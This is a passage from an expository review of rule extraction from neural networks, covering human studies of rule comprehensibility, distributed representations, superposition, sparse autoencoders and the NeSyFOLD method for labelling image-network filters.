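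Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of MIPS's failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries into the lookup table. A person can often still see the pattern, but the search for an exact formula fails, as it did for the task of subtracting one absolute value from another. Other networks store information as continuous quantities, so there are no discrete states to find. This happened in networks that had to output the number that had occurred most often so far. These cases are a practical example of Kolen's worry, although MIPS fails visibly instead of returning a false automaton.

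MIPS also has trouble as the number of bits grows, because it tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 40,320 ways for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why it found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. It also solved addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

The networks in these experiments were small. No task in the MIPS benchmark needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one. Weiss and colleagues used larger networks, but the languages they recovered exactly needed at most ten states, and no alphabet in their experiments had more than 38 symbols. Automata don't extend easily to natural language, since they need a transition for every symbol in every state. An automaton with ten states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have half a million transitions, unless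 many words could share one. Michaud and colleagues left larger networks, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to future work.

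## Whether people understand the extracted rules

The third premise is that people can understand both the structure and the predicates of the extracted rules. Researchers can test understanding of the structure separately by writing rules whose predicates are all clear and measuring what people can do with them.

### Measuring size and testing readers

Most work on extraction judges comprehensibility by size, as Craven and Shavlik did with their trees. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a more elaborate measure, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2016 for decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules. A decision set scores better if it has fewer, shorter rules and if fewer cases satisfy two rules at once. A program can calculate all these measures instantly and minimise them during learning, but they are proxies, useful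 only if they reflect what readers can do with the rules.

Testing readers takes more work. Participants may have to predict the output for a new case, say whether it would change if one condition changed, notice when the rules give a bad answer, or solve problems after the rules are taken away. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

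Few papers on extraction include such tests. The 79 studies in Stan's review that extracted symbolic knowledge from trained networks focused on building readable substitutes for the whole network and checking that they were faithful to it. Stan recommended adding user studies, or protocols designed for auditors, when the stakes are high. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments with rules and simple models that were not extracted from networks. This evidence is still relevant to how a rule's structure affects understanding, since readers see the same text whatever its origin. But the rules in these experiments are usually shorter and tidier than extracted ones.

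### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The same decisions can be written as a list of rules, a tree or a decision table, which is a grid of combinations of conditions and their outcomes. Huysmans and colleagues compared these formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Participants answering questions about credit scoring preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. But in a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues, users preferred trees to tables for games. The best format may therefore depend on the task, and counting conditions can't show whether it does.

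Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity cost readers the most. They wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. Participants answered three kinds of question with the rules in front of them:

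- Prediction: what would the system recommend for this alien?
- Verification: does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- What-if: if one observation changed, would the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation change?

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three about recipes and three about medicines, and recruited 150 people for each. They varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of items in each rule's output, the number of times a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. Some decision sets defined it once on a separate line and then used its name, while others repeated the full combination each time. The table shows the average effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

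| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more item in each output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +7.9 s | +13.0 s |

The number of concepts and how they were presented had statistically significant effects in both settings. The effects of lines and output items were significant in only one setting, and repeating conditions had no significant effect in either. Counting symbols would not capture these differences, since a new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines.

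Lage and colleagues were surprised that naming concepts slowed people down, because breaking a complicated rule into smaller steps should make it easier. They suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. The study's design may also have put names at a disadvantage, because each named concept added a line and appeared only twice, so it saved little repetition. A name that replaces the same three conditions in fifty rules might well be worth the time it takes to look up.

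None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is encouraging, but ten lines is a short rule set, and the results only cover people who could already read a small decision set. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who had not answered a full set of practice questions correctly, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. Many of the others were probably rushing to collect their payment, but some may have been unable to follow the rules.

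People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than to make predictions, and they got more of the what-if questions wrong. In the two experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a what-if question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a prediction. An engineer who wants to know how a network will behave under changed conditions is asking what-if questions, so a test of prediction alone would probably overstate how well the rules help the engineer answer them.

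### Noticing when a model is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simple, visible model helps people catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. The model estimated New York apartment prices with a weighted sum, so it resembled the harder promoter rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

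In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and finally gave their own estimate. The people who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights guessed less accurately than the other groups, including the two that saw a model without its weights.

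The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than people who had the black box. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. For a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights again made worse estimates than those with the black box, and people with no model did best.

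Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People therefore needed a reason to check whether the model suited the case, and the extra information was not harmful in itself.

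These participants were laypeople judging prices, and an engineer looking for faults might examine the weights more critically. Even so, the people who could best predict the two-feature model were no better at noticing when it was wrong, and premise 3 tends to treat these two abilities as one.

### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed a more demanding standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises his three levels of machine learning. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned to people so they can use it. By this standard, a system that produces a set of rules is strong, but only a test on people can show that it is ultra-strong.

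To test for ultra-strong learning, researchers compare two groups. One studies only examples, while the other studies examples together with an explanation of the learned rules. Both then solve new problems without help. The effect of the explanation is

effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it

The effect is positive if people learned something from the explanation that they had not picked up from the examples, and negative if they would have been better off without it.

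Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) carried out the first such demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules directly from examples and background knowledge, without a neural network. Participants could not work out a concept about relations between things from examples alone, but they could apply the machine's definition correctly. People can therefore easily use some concepts that they struggle to discover, once someone has written them down. If a network has learned such a concept, extracting the rule could be very useful to people.

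A separate experiment tested predicates that the program had invented. How well people understood the rules depended on how complex they were and whether they contained predicates without meaningful names. One rule set can therefore be harder to understand than another of the same size.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

Rules can also have a negative effect, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They first tried to teach people the rules a program had learned for winning noughts and crosses. Three trials, with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the information. They then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, which a player wins by holding a whole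 island or three sources of the same resource. The positions and winning moves correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise the game.

The program had learned three rules for the player who moves first in noughts and crosses. The rules refer to pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
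- To win in two moves, move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none.
- To win in three moves, move so that you have exactly one pair and your opponent's reply leaves you with no pairs but in a position where you can win in two.

Participants answered 15 questions, studied nine positions and then answered 15 more. While studying, everyone saw the correct moves, but only one group also saw text and pictures that used the rules to explain those moves. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers whose initial scores were near the average.

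The explanations made no difference to questions about winning in one move. They improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and reduced it on wins in three (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Correcting for three comparisons would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the result for wins in three moves meets, so the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A second sample, of university students, had only two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to be conclusive.

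All three rules were correct, so errors in the rules can't explain the harm. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the longest one. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" and forgets the rest has a simple instruction that often leads to a bad move. Without the explanation, the same person would have had to examine the position.

They propose that a rule helps people only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. They estimate this work by counting the symbols in every expression a computer would process while following the rule. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, because people would do the same thing without it.

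The other limit concerns learning. Ai and colleagues treat a learner as someone searching through possible rule sets, and they calculate how many there are:

number of possible rule sets = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses, m the number of templates a clause can follow, p the number of available predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. The island game has four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per clause, so the formula simplifies to 32ⁿ. It gives about a thousand possibilities for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven, the length of the rule for winning in three moves. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online workers could learn about two clauses and the students about four.

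The formula shows how quickly difficulty might grow with length, but the trial is weak evidence for the exact limits. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the written answers of 30 online workers and 13 students, and only one of the three rules was long enough to exceed them. People given an explanation may also not search through possible rules in this way. Still, a correct rule of only seven clauses made people play worse.

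### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, researchers wrote templates to turn rules into English, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. A logic program first learned a strategy for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit, and several language models then translated it into plain English. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the results. Experts made the final selection, and for one task they had to reject high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit.

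The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If a test splits them so that the smaller group contains a share p of the total, it provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, and one that separates one from seven provides about 0.54. Participants scored more for choosing more informative tests. After training on circuits, they also answered questions about blocked water pipes and about finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

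Of the 144 people analysed, 40 received no explanation, 62 received explanations from the language models and 42 received short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects. In an exploratory analysis, the experts' text helped people who had done well on their first circuit question, while the language models' text did not. This result is tentative because it is based on 56 people divided among three groups, and the benefit on the other two subjects appeared only after further subdivision.

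Language models scored the new explanations higher than the templates from earlier trials, although the templates had helped people learn. The scoring criteria included depth and level of detail, which may have favoured longer text. A language model's rating of clarity is therefore also only a proxy for human understanding, and it was a poor proxy in this case.

### Plausibility and the feeling of understanding

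Shortness is harder to defend as a measure of comprehensibility if people don't prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of learned rules, meaning how likely a person is to accept a rule as an explanation. Across four subject areas, they found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of them people preferred longer ones.

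One reason may be the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of conditions more probable than one of those conditions alone. "The applicant is a careful saver with a steady job" can't be more probable than "the applicant has a steady job", but it may sound more convincing. Extra conditions can likewise make a rule seem better supported than it is. A very short rule, by contrast, can be easy to apply but unconvincing. Few engineers would accept "never raise an alarm" as an account of how a power plant should be monitored.

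Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rules people found convincing, and a reader can find a rule convincing without being able to apply it, so the finding doesn't show that people understand longer rules better. But it undermines the habit of using shortness as a general measure of interpretability. Short rules may be easier to apply but harder to believe, so reporting only their length leaves open whether users will accept them. And if extraction programs add conditions to make rules more convincing, users may trust rules that are no more accurate than before.

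Confidence is also an unreliable sign of understanding. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people who had the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the predictions, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Lage and colleagues found that ratings of difficulty closely followed response times, although complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. They note that participants earned more per hour if they worked quickly, which may have influenced the ratings. They also cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations from a medical decision system increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much.

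Asking people to state the rule seems more informative than asking them to rate how clear it is, because a researcher can check a written description against the rule. In the island game, online workers who could describe the one-move strategy clearly had chosen the right move 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% to 42% for those who could not. These percentages exaggerate people's difficulties, because Ai and colleagues preferred to ask about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

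### Rule sets with thousands of rules

The largest decision sets in Lage and colleagues' experiments had about ten lines. Some of the networks described earlier needed far more. DeepRED extracted 128 rules for parity of eight inputs, Thrun's robot arm needed thousands of rules to cover most positions, and VIPER's tree for a running robot had 9,757 nodes. If each extra line continued to add a little over a second, answering one question with 1,000 rules would take 17 to 20 minutes. This long extrapolation is probably optimistic, since people would tire and lose their place. The experiments therefore give no reason to think anyone could understand such a rule set by reading it, and they suggest that even much smaller ones could mislead people who remember only parts of them.

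Software can spare people from reading most of the rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that a rule set can describe the whole model, while the single rule that applies to a case can explain that case. A program can find this rule immediately, however many others there are. For a balanced tree of 9,757 nodes, it would display a path of about 12 or 13 questions. But a reader may learn little about other cases from a rule that is correct for one. With the parity rules, the program would show all eight inputs and the answer "odd", and a reader could look at many such rules without realising that the network was counting.

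A lookup program also doesn't help much with prediction, because anyone who wants the network's answer to a particular case can run the network. Rules are more useful for questions about whole classes of cases. Suppose a bank asks whether any applicant with a past default could get a loan. If the bank has thousands of "and" rules for approval, a program can check each one and list those that such an applicant could satisfy. Answering the same question about the network can be extremely hard, as Wurm's results show. Such a program partly answers Muehlhauser's doubt about systems with 100,000 rules, since people can get reliable answers about the rules without reading them all. The answers apply to the network only where the rules match it, and someone still has to think of the right questions. Software could help with that by pointing out unusual cases, as the note in the fourth apartment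 experiment did.

Hierarchy could also reduce the burden by letting a person study one concept at a time. A thousand rules, for example, might define 100 concepts with ten rules each. After the island game trial, Ai and colleagues recommended teaching complicated strategies in small steps, and in a 2023 study, step-by-step explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient method of sorting lists. However, the circuit experiment also taught its strategy in three stages and found no overall benefit. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that each new concept adds work for the reader, so a hierarchy must use the concept often enough to make up for it. Readers also save time only if they can rely on a concept's name without going back to its definition, so the names have to match what the predicates stand for in the network.

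## Distributed representations and the meaning of the predicates

In a network that assesses loan applications, the predicates in the rules can be the network's own inputs, and "savings" means whatever the bank entered in that field. An image network's inputs are pixel values. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 of them, and rules about individual values would not be useful. The rules have to refer to hidden units, or to something calculated from them, and someone then has to find out what these quantities mean.

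### Local and distributed codes

In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart distinguished local codes, in which each item has its own unit, from distributed codes, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge sentences such as "dogs have fur". Eight of its input units code the attribute. For the seven attributes in the first training set, two of these units always stay off and the other six switch on and off in pairs, so the code amounts to this:

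| Attribute | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | on | off | off |
| Fins | off | on | off |
| Gills | off | off | on |
| Legs | on | on | off |
| Paws | on | off | on |
| Fur | off | on | on |
| Fleas | on | on | on |

Each pair is on for more than one attribute. Pair A is on for scales, legs, paws and fleas, which have little in common, so a rule that began "if pair A is on" could be short and exact and still mean almost nothing to a reader.

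Distribution has advantages for the network, though. Twenty on-off units can represent 20 items in a local code but 1,048,576 in a distributed one. A distributed code can also tolerate damage better. In a local code with one unit per attribute, the network loses an attribute when a unit fails. In the distributed code here, any one of the six units can fail and all seven attributes still have different patterns, even though a local code would need seven units. Distribution also helps a network generalise, because what it learns about one pattern affects its response to overlapping patterns.

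The disadvantage is that items can get mixed up. If the network had to represent scales and fins at the same time, pairs A and B would both be on, which is the pattern for legs.

### Smolensky's coffee, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

In 1988 Paul Smolensky argued that symbolic rules can only approximate what a network with distributed representations does, because the exact laws concern activations and weights, which lie below the level of concepts. He compared the rules to classical mechanics, which works well in many conditions, and the exact laws to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate and covers more cases.

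His best-known example is coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a representation of hot brown liquid touching porcelain, not of coffee in general. The same subtraction for a tin of ground coffee would leave a representation of dry brown powder touching metal. These representations are similar but not identical, so the network has a family of coffee patterns and no single symbol for coffee. A rule that mentions "coffee" may work most of the time, but it will fail wherever the differences between these patterns affect the output.

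Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought needs symbols with parts that can be recombined. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a separate pattern, a mind could easily have one and lack the other. Adding up patterns for "John", "loves" and "Mary" doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is the same for both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network with this ability must be an implementation of a symbol system, not an alternative to one.

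Their disagreement about human minds also matters for extraction. If a network's hidden states are made of recurring parts, predicates can name the parts and the rules can be exact, but if the parts change with their context, any fixed name will be slightly wrong. Trained networks probably include both kinds. The binary adder that MIPS turned into a Python program had cleanly separated states. The parity network with weak weights was closer to Smolensky's description, because its "odd" state faded as it read 0s.

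### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey and colleagues used their network to question whether beliefs exist. They argued that everyday psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs have three properties.

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose just one. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
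- They are semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content and that we can generalise about the people who share it.
- They play a causal role. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either fact shows that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one Clouseau used.

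A set of rules has all these properties. We can delete one rule, read it, or check whether it applied to a particular case.

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 73 weights and biases in total. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. They trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's, and no identifiable part of it held the extra sentence. In both networks, each answer depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it senseless to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur had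 played a role in a particular answer. They didn't claim that human memory works this way, but they concluded that if it does, nothing in it corresponds to beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

The comparison between the two sets of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Renumbering the four hidden units gives 24 arrangements of the same network. If the units use the sigmoid function, one can also reverse any of them, so that it is on when it used to be off, and adjust the output unit to compensate. This gives 16 versions of each arrangement. At least 384 different-looking sets of weights can therefore compute the same function, and two networks trained on identical sentences may differ in almost every weight.

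The input code suggests another reason why no weight stores "dogs have fur". A single principle covers all sixteen sentences: dogs and cats have an attribute if at least two of the pairs A, B and C are on, and fish have it if fewer than two are. The principle also gives the right answers for cats' legs and cats' scales, and for "fish have eggs", since the code for eggs switches on only one of the six paired units. The network may not have learned this principle. If it did, it stored no list of sentences, and an M-of-N rule could describe the network briefly and faithfully even though the network contains no separate beliefs. But the condition "at least two pairs are on" has no meaning outside the code that the experimenters chose.

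Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in the activations. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Other sentences give other points, so each sentence can have a separate pattern even though they all share the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a belief can last for years, while a pattern disappears with the next input. Other critics then proposed identifying the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply was that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle, whereas one of Clouseau's two beliefs can be active without the other.

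The point about duration is a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't affect rule extraction. The predicate "the image contains a bed" only has to be true or false while the network is processing that image. Extraction would be possible if the pattern had parts that vary separately and affect the output separately. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of discrete parts might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

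### Superposition

Many researchers now look for these parts among directions in the space of activations. They call such a direction a feature if it seems to stand for one property of the input. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if they are allowed to interfere with one another. Suppose the directions point to the corners of a triangle:

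v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. One can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
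| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.25, we get every row right except the last, where the three features cancel out and the layer looks empty. Single units are a much worse guide to which features are present. Unit 2 is at 0 when there are no features, when feature 1 occurs alone, when features 2 and 3 occur together, and when all three do. The rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5, then feature 2 is present" is right when feature 2 occurs alone but misses it whenever feature 3 is also present.

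This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes little interference when features are rare. If each of three features independently occurs in 1% of cases, two or more occur together in about 3 cases in 10,000. If each occurs in 30% of cases, two or more occur together in about 22 cases in 100. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks trained to reproduce their inputs learn such arrangements, including triangles, when the features are rare enough.

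Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a single unit in a larger network may respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. This is a problem for decompositional methods such as DeepRED, whose intermediate rules have conditions like "unit 2 is above 0.5". Such a condition may be perfectly accurate without matching any concept that has a name in English.

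### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations x of one layer, calculates the strengths f of a large number of possible features, and uses them to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Training minimises

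‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. A person or a program then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The reconstruction is never perfect. If it accounts for 95% of the variation in the activations, the other 5% may be noise, but it may also include features that occur too rarely to be worth a dictionary entry. Rules written in terms of the dictionary can't include those features. As in the power plant example, the average error can be small even when what matters most is missing.

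The penalty can also favour the wrong features. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together produce the point (0.5, 0.87), which is at distance 1 from the centre. Describing this point with the two true features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a new entry that points straight at it incurs a penalty of only 1. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore add an entry for the combination.

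Something similar happens when one feature implies another. Suppose a network represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", two directions at right angles. Using both entries incurs a penalty of 2, but a single entry for the combination incurs only √2, or about 1.41. The "animal" entry then stays off for dogs and comes to mean "animal other than a dog". Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it absorption. Anyone who looked at cats, horses and cows to name the entry would call it "animal", and a rule using that name would mislead readers about dogs. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, replacing "dog" with entries for different breeds, so the available predicates depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

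The dictionary can also vary between training runs on the same network. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations found different features when only their random starting weights differed. When they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The shared features may well be real properties of the network. The others could still be useful for describing it, but anyone who builds rules on them, as researchers have begun to do for language models, should expect another run to produce rules about different things.

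Even a feature with a clear meaning may not affect the network's answer. Sawant and Krejčí make this point about linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a layer's activations. A probe can show that the information is present, but not whether or how the network uses it.

### NeSyFOLD: from image filters to rules

Convolutional networks are more likely to yield predicates that can be named. These image networks slide small patterns of weights, called filters or kernels, across a picture to map where each pattern occurs. Filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to recognisable objects. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, approximated such filters with a logic program. They found that the filters used in the program reacted strongly to sets of similar images, which divided a class into distinct subclasses. The approximation lost information,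 especially when they chained several layers together.

People had to name ERIC's predicates. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) automated this step as part of a complete method for extracting named rules from an image network.

1. Train the network. They used VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to classify photographs of rooms, roads and traffic signs.
2. Make the filters binary. For each image, the program reduces a filter's map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The filter counts as on if this number exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
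3. Learn the rules. The table of ons and offs goes to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". It adds conditions until a rule covers many examples of a class and few others. It then swaps the positive and negative examples and runs again to learn the exceptions. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the answer.
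4. Label the predicates. For every filter in the rules, the program finds the ten images that activate it most, from a collection in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. It calculates how much of the area highlighted by the filter each object occupies, and names the filter after the object with the highest score. Other objects with nearly the same score go into the name as well.

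In one example, the learned rule is that an image belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is on, filter 3 is off and a certain exception doesn't apply. Once the filters are labelled, the rule becomes that an image shows a bathroom if there is a bathtub, there is no bed and the exception doesn't apply. When new images are classified, the rules replace all the layers after the filters.

The second step discards a lot of information. If a filter averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, its threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8, so a response of 9 counts the same as 30, and 8.7 counts the same as 0.

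Padalkar and colleagues also retrained the network with a method called Elite BackProp, which makes each class rely on only a few filters. The table gives the results for this version. Size is the total number of conditions in the rules, and the last column gives ERIC's for comparison. The original network's accuracy is from before the retraining.

| Task | Original network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Rules' fidelity | Size | ERIC's size |
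|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 | 52 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 | 118 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 91% | 92% | 7 | 127 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 78% | 82% | 23 | 176 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 | 171 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 | 626 |

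NeSyFOLD's rule sets are far smaller than ERIC's, and its accuracy and fidelity are higher where ERIC's are known. With two or three classes, the rules describe the network fairly well. With ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with the network on about half the images, so they explain very little. Padalkar and colleagues think more information is lost with more classes because more filters have to be made binary. A follow-up paper, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), again attributes this loss to making the filters binary after training. It reports 9% better accuracy and 53% smaller rule sets with a different training method.

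### A faithful rule with the wrong label

The rule set's accuracy, fidelity and size don't depend on the labels, because the program that applies the rule uses filter 54 whatever we call it. If we swapped "bathtub" and "bed" throughout the rule set, these figures would stay the same but readers would be badly misinformed, so the labels need to be tested separately.

One reason a label can be wrong is that it comes from the ten strongest responses, while the rule uses every response above the threshold. In the example above, the threshold is 8.8, which is below the filter's average response of 10. The filter's ten strongest images might all show bathtubs, while hundreds of weaker ones above the threshold show sinks or white tiles. The rule would still be faithful, because it correctly states what follows when the filter is on. But a person who read "bathtub" would expect the network to be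 less confident about a bathroom with only a shower, which might not be the case.

The scoring formula may cause errors too. The paper calls the score "intersection over union", which normally penalises an object for extending beyond the highlighted area, but the published formula divides only by the highlighted area and so omits this penalty. Walls and floors fill a large part of many photographs, so a filter could get the label "wall" or "floor" just because one is behind the object it responds to.

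Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels on the two versions of the network for three of the tasks. They took test images that the rules had classified correctly, found the rule that applied, and looked at the area highlighted by each filter that was on. If they could see at least one object from the filter's label there, they counted the label as correct. Labels with more objects were correct more often, since a label like "cabinets, door" counts as correct if either object is visible. The retrained network's labels were correct more often overall, with fewer objects per label.

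This check is useful, but it excludes images that the rules got wrong, where a bad label could do the most harm. It also covers only filters that are on. The bathroom rule requires the "bed" filter to be off, which a reader will take to mean that there is no bed in the picture. Testing that would require counting how often the filter stays off when there is a bed.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 test images contain a bed. The filter is on for 200 images, and 190 of those contain a bed, so the label is right 95% of the time when the filter is on. The other 110 images with beds are among the 800 where the filter is off, so nearly 14% of those 800 contain a bed. The name "bed" would therefore be considerably less reliable in a rule that requires the filter to be off than in one that requires it to be on.

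Systems that combine rules written by people with a network that learns the predicates can have the same problem. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) notes that when training checks only the final answer, these systems often predict accurately with predicates that encode unrelated concepts. For example, the correct rule might be "answer yes if exactly one of the two pictures shows a bed". A network whose "bed" predicate detects the absence of a bed will still always give the right answer, because exactly one picture has a bed whenever exactly one has none.

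Labelling is much easier when the possible meanings are few and known in advance. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports an experiment in which a network read handwritten digits that stood for the crosses, noughts and empty squares of a three-by-three board. The network had three output units for each square. After training, the researchers checked whether each unit consistently responded to one of the three symbols and named it accordingly. With three units and three candidates, a mistake would be easy to find. There is no short list of candidates for a filter that may respond to any object, texture or combination of objects, so its label is harder to check.

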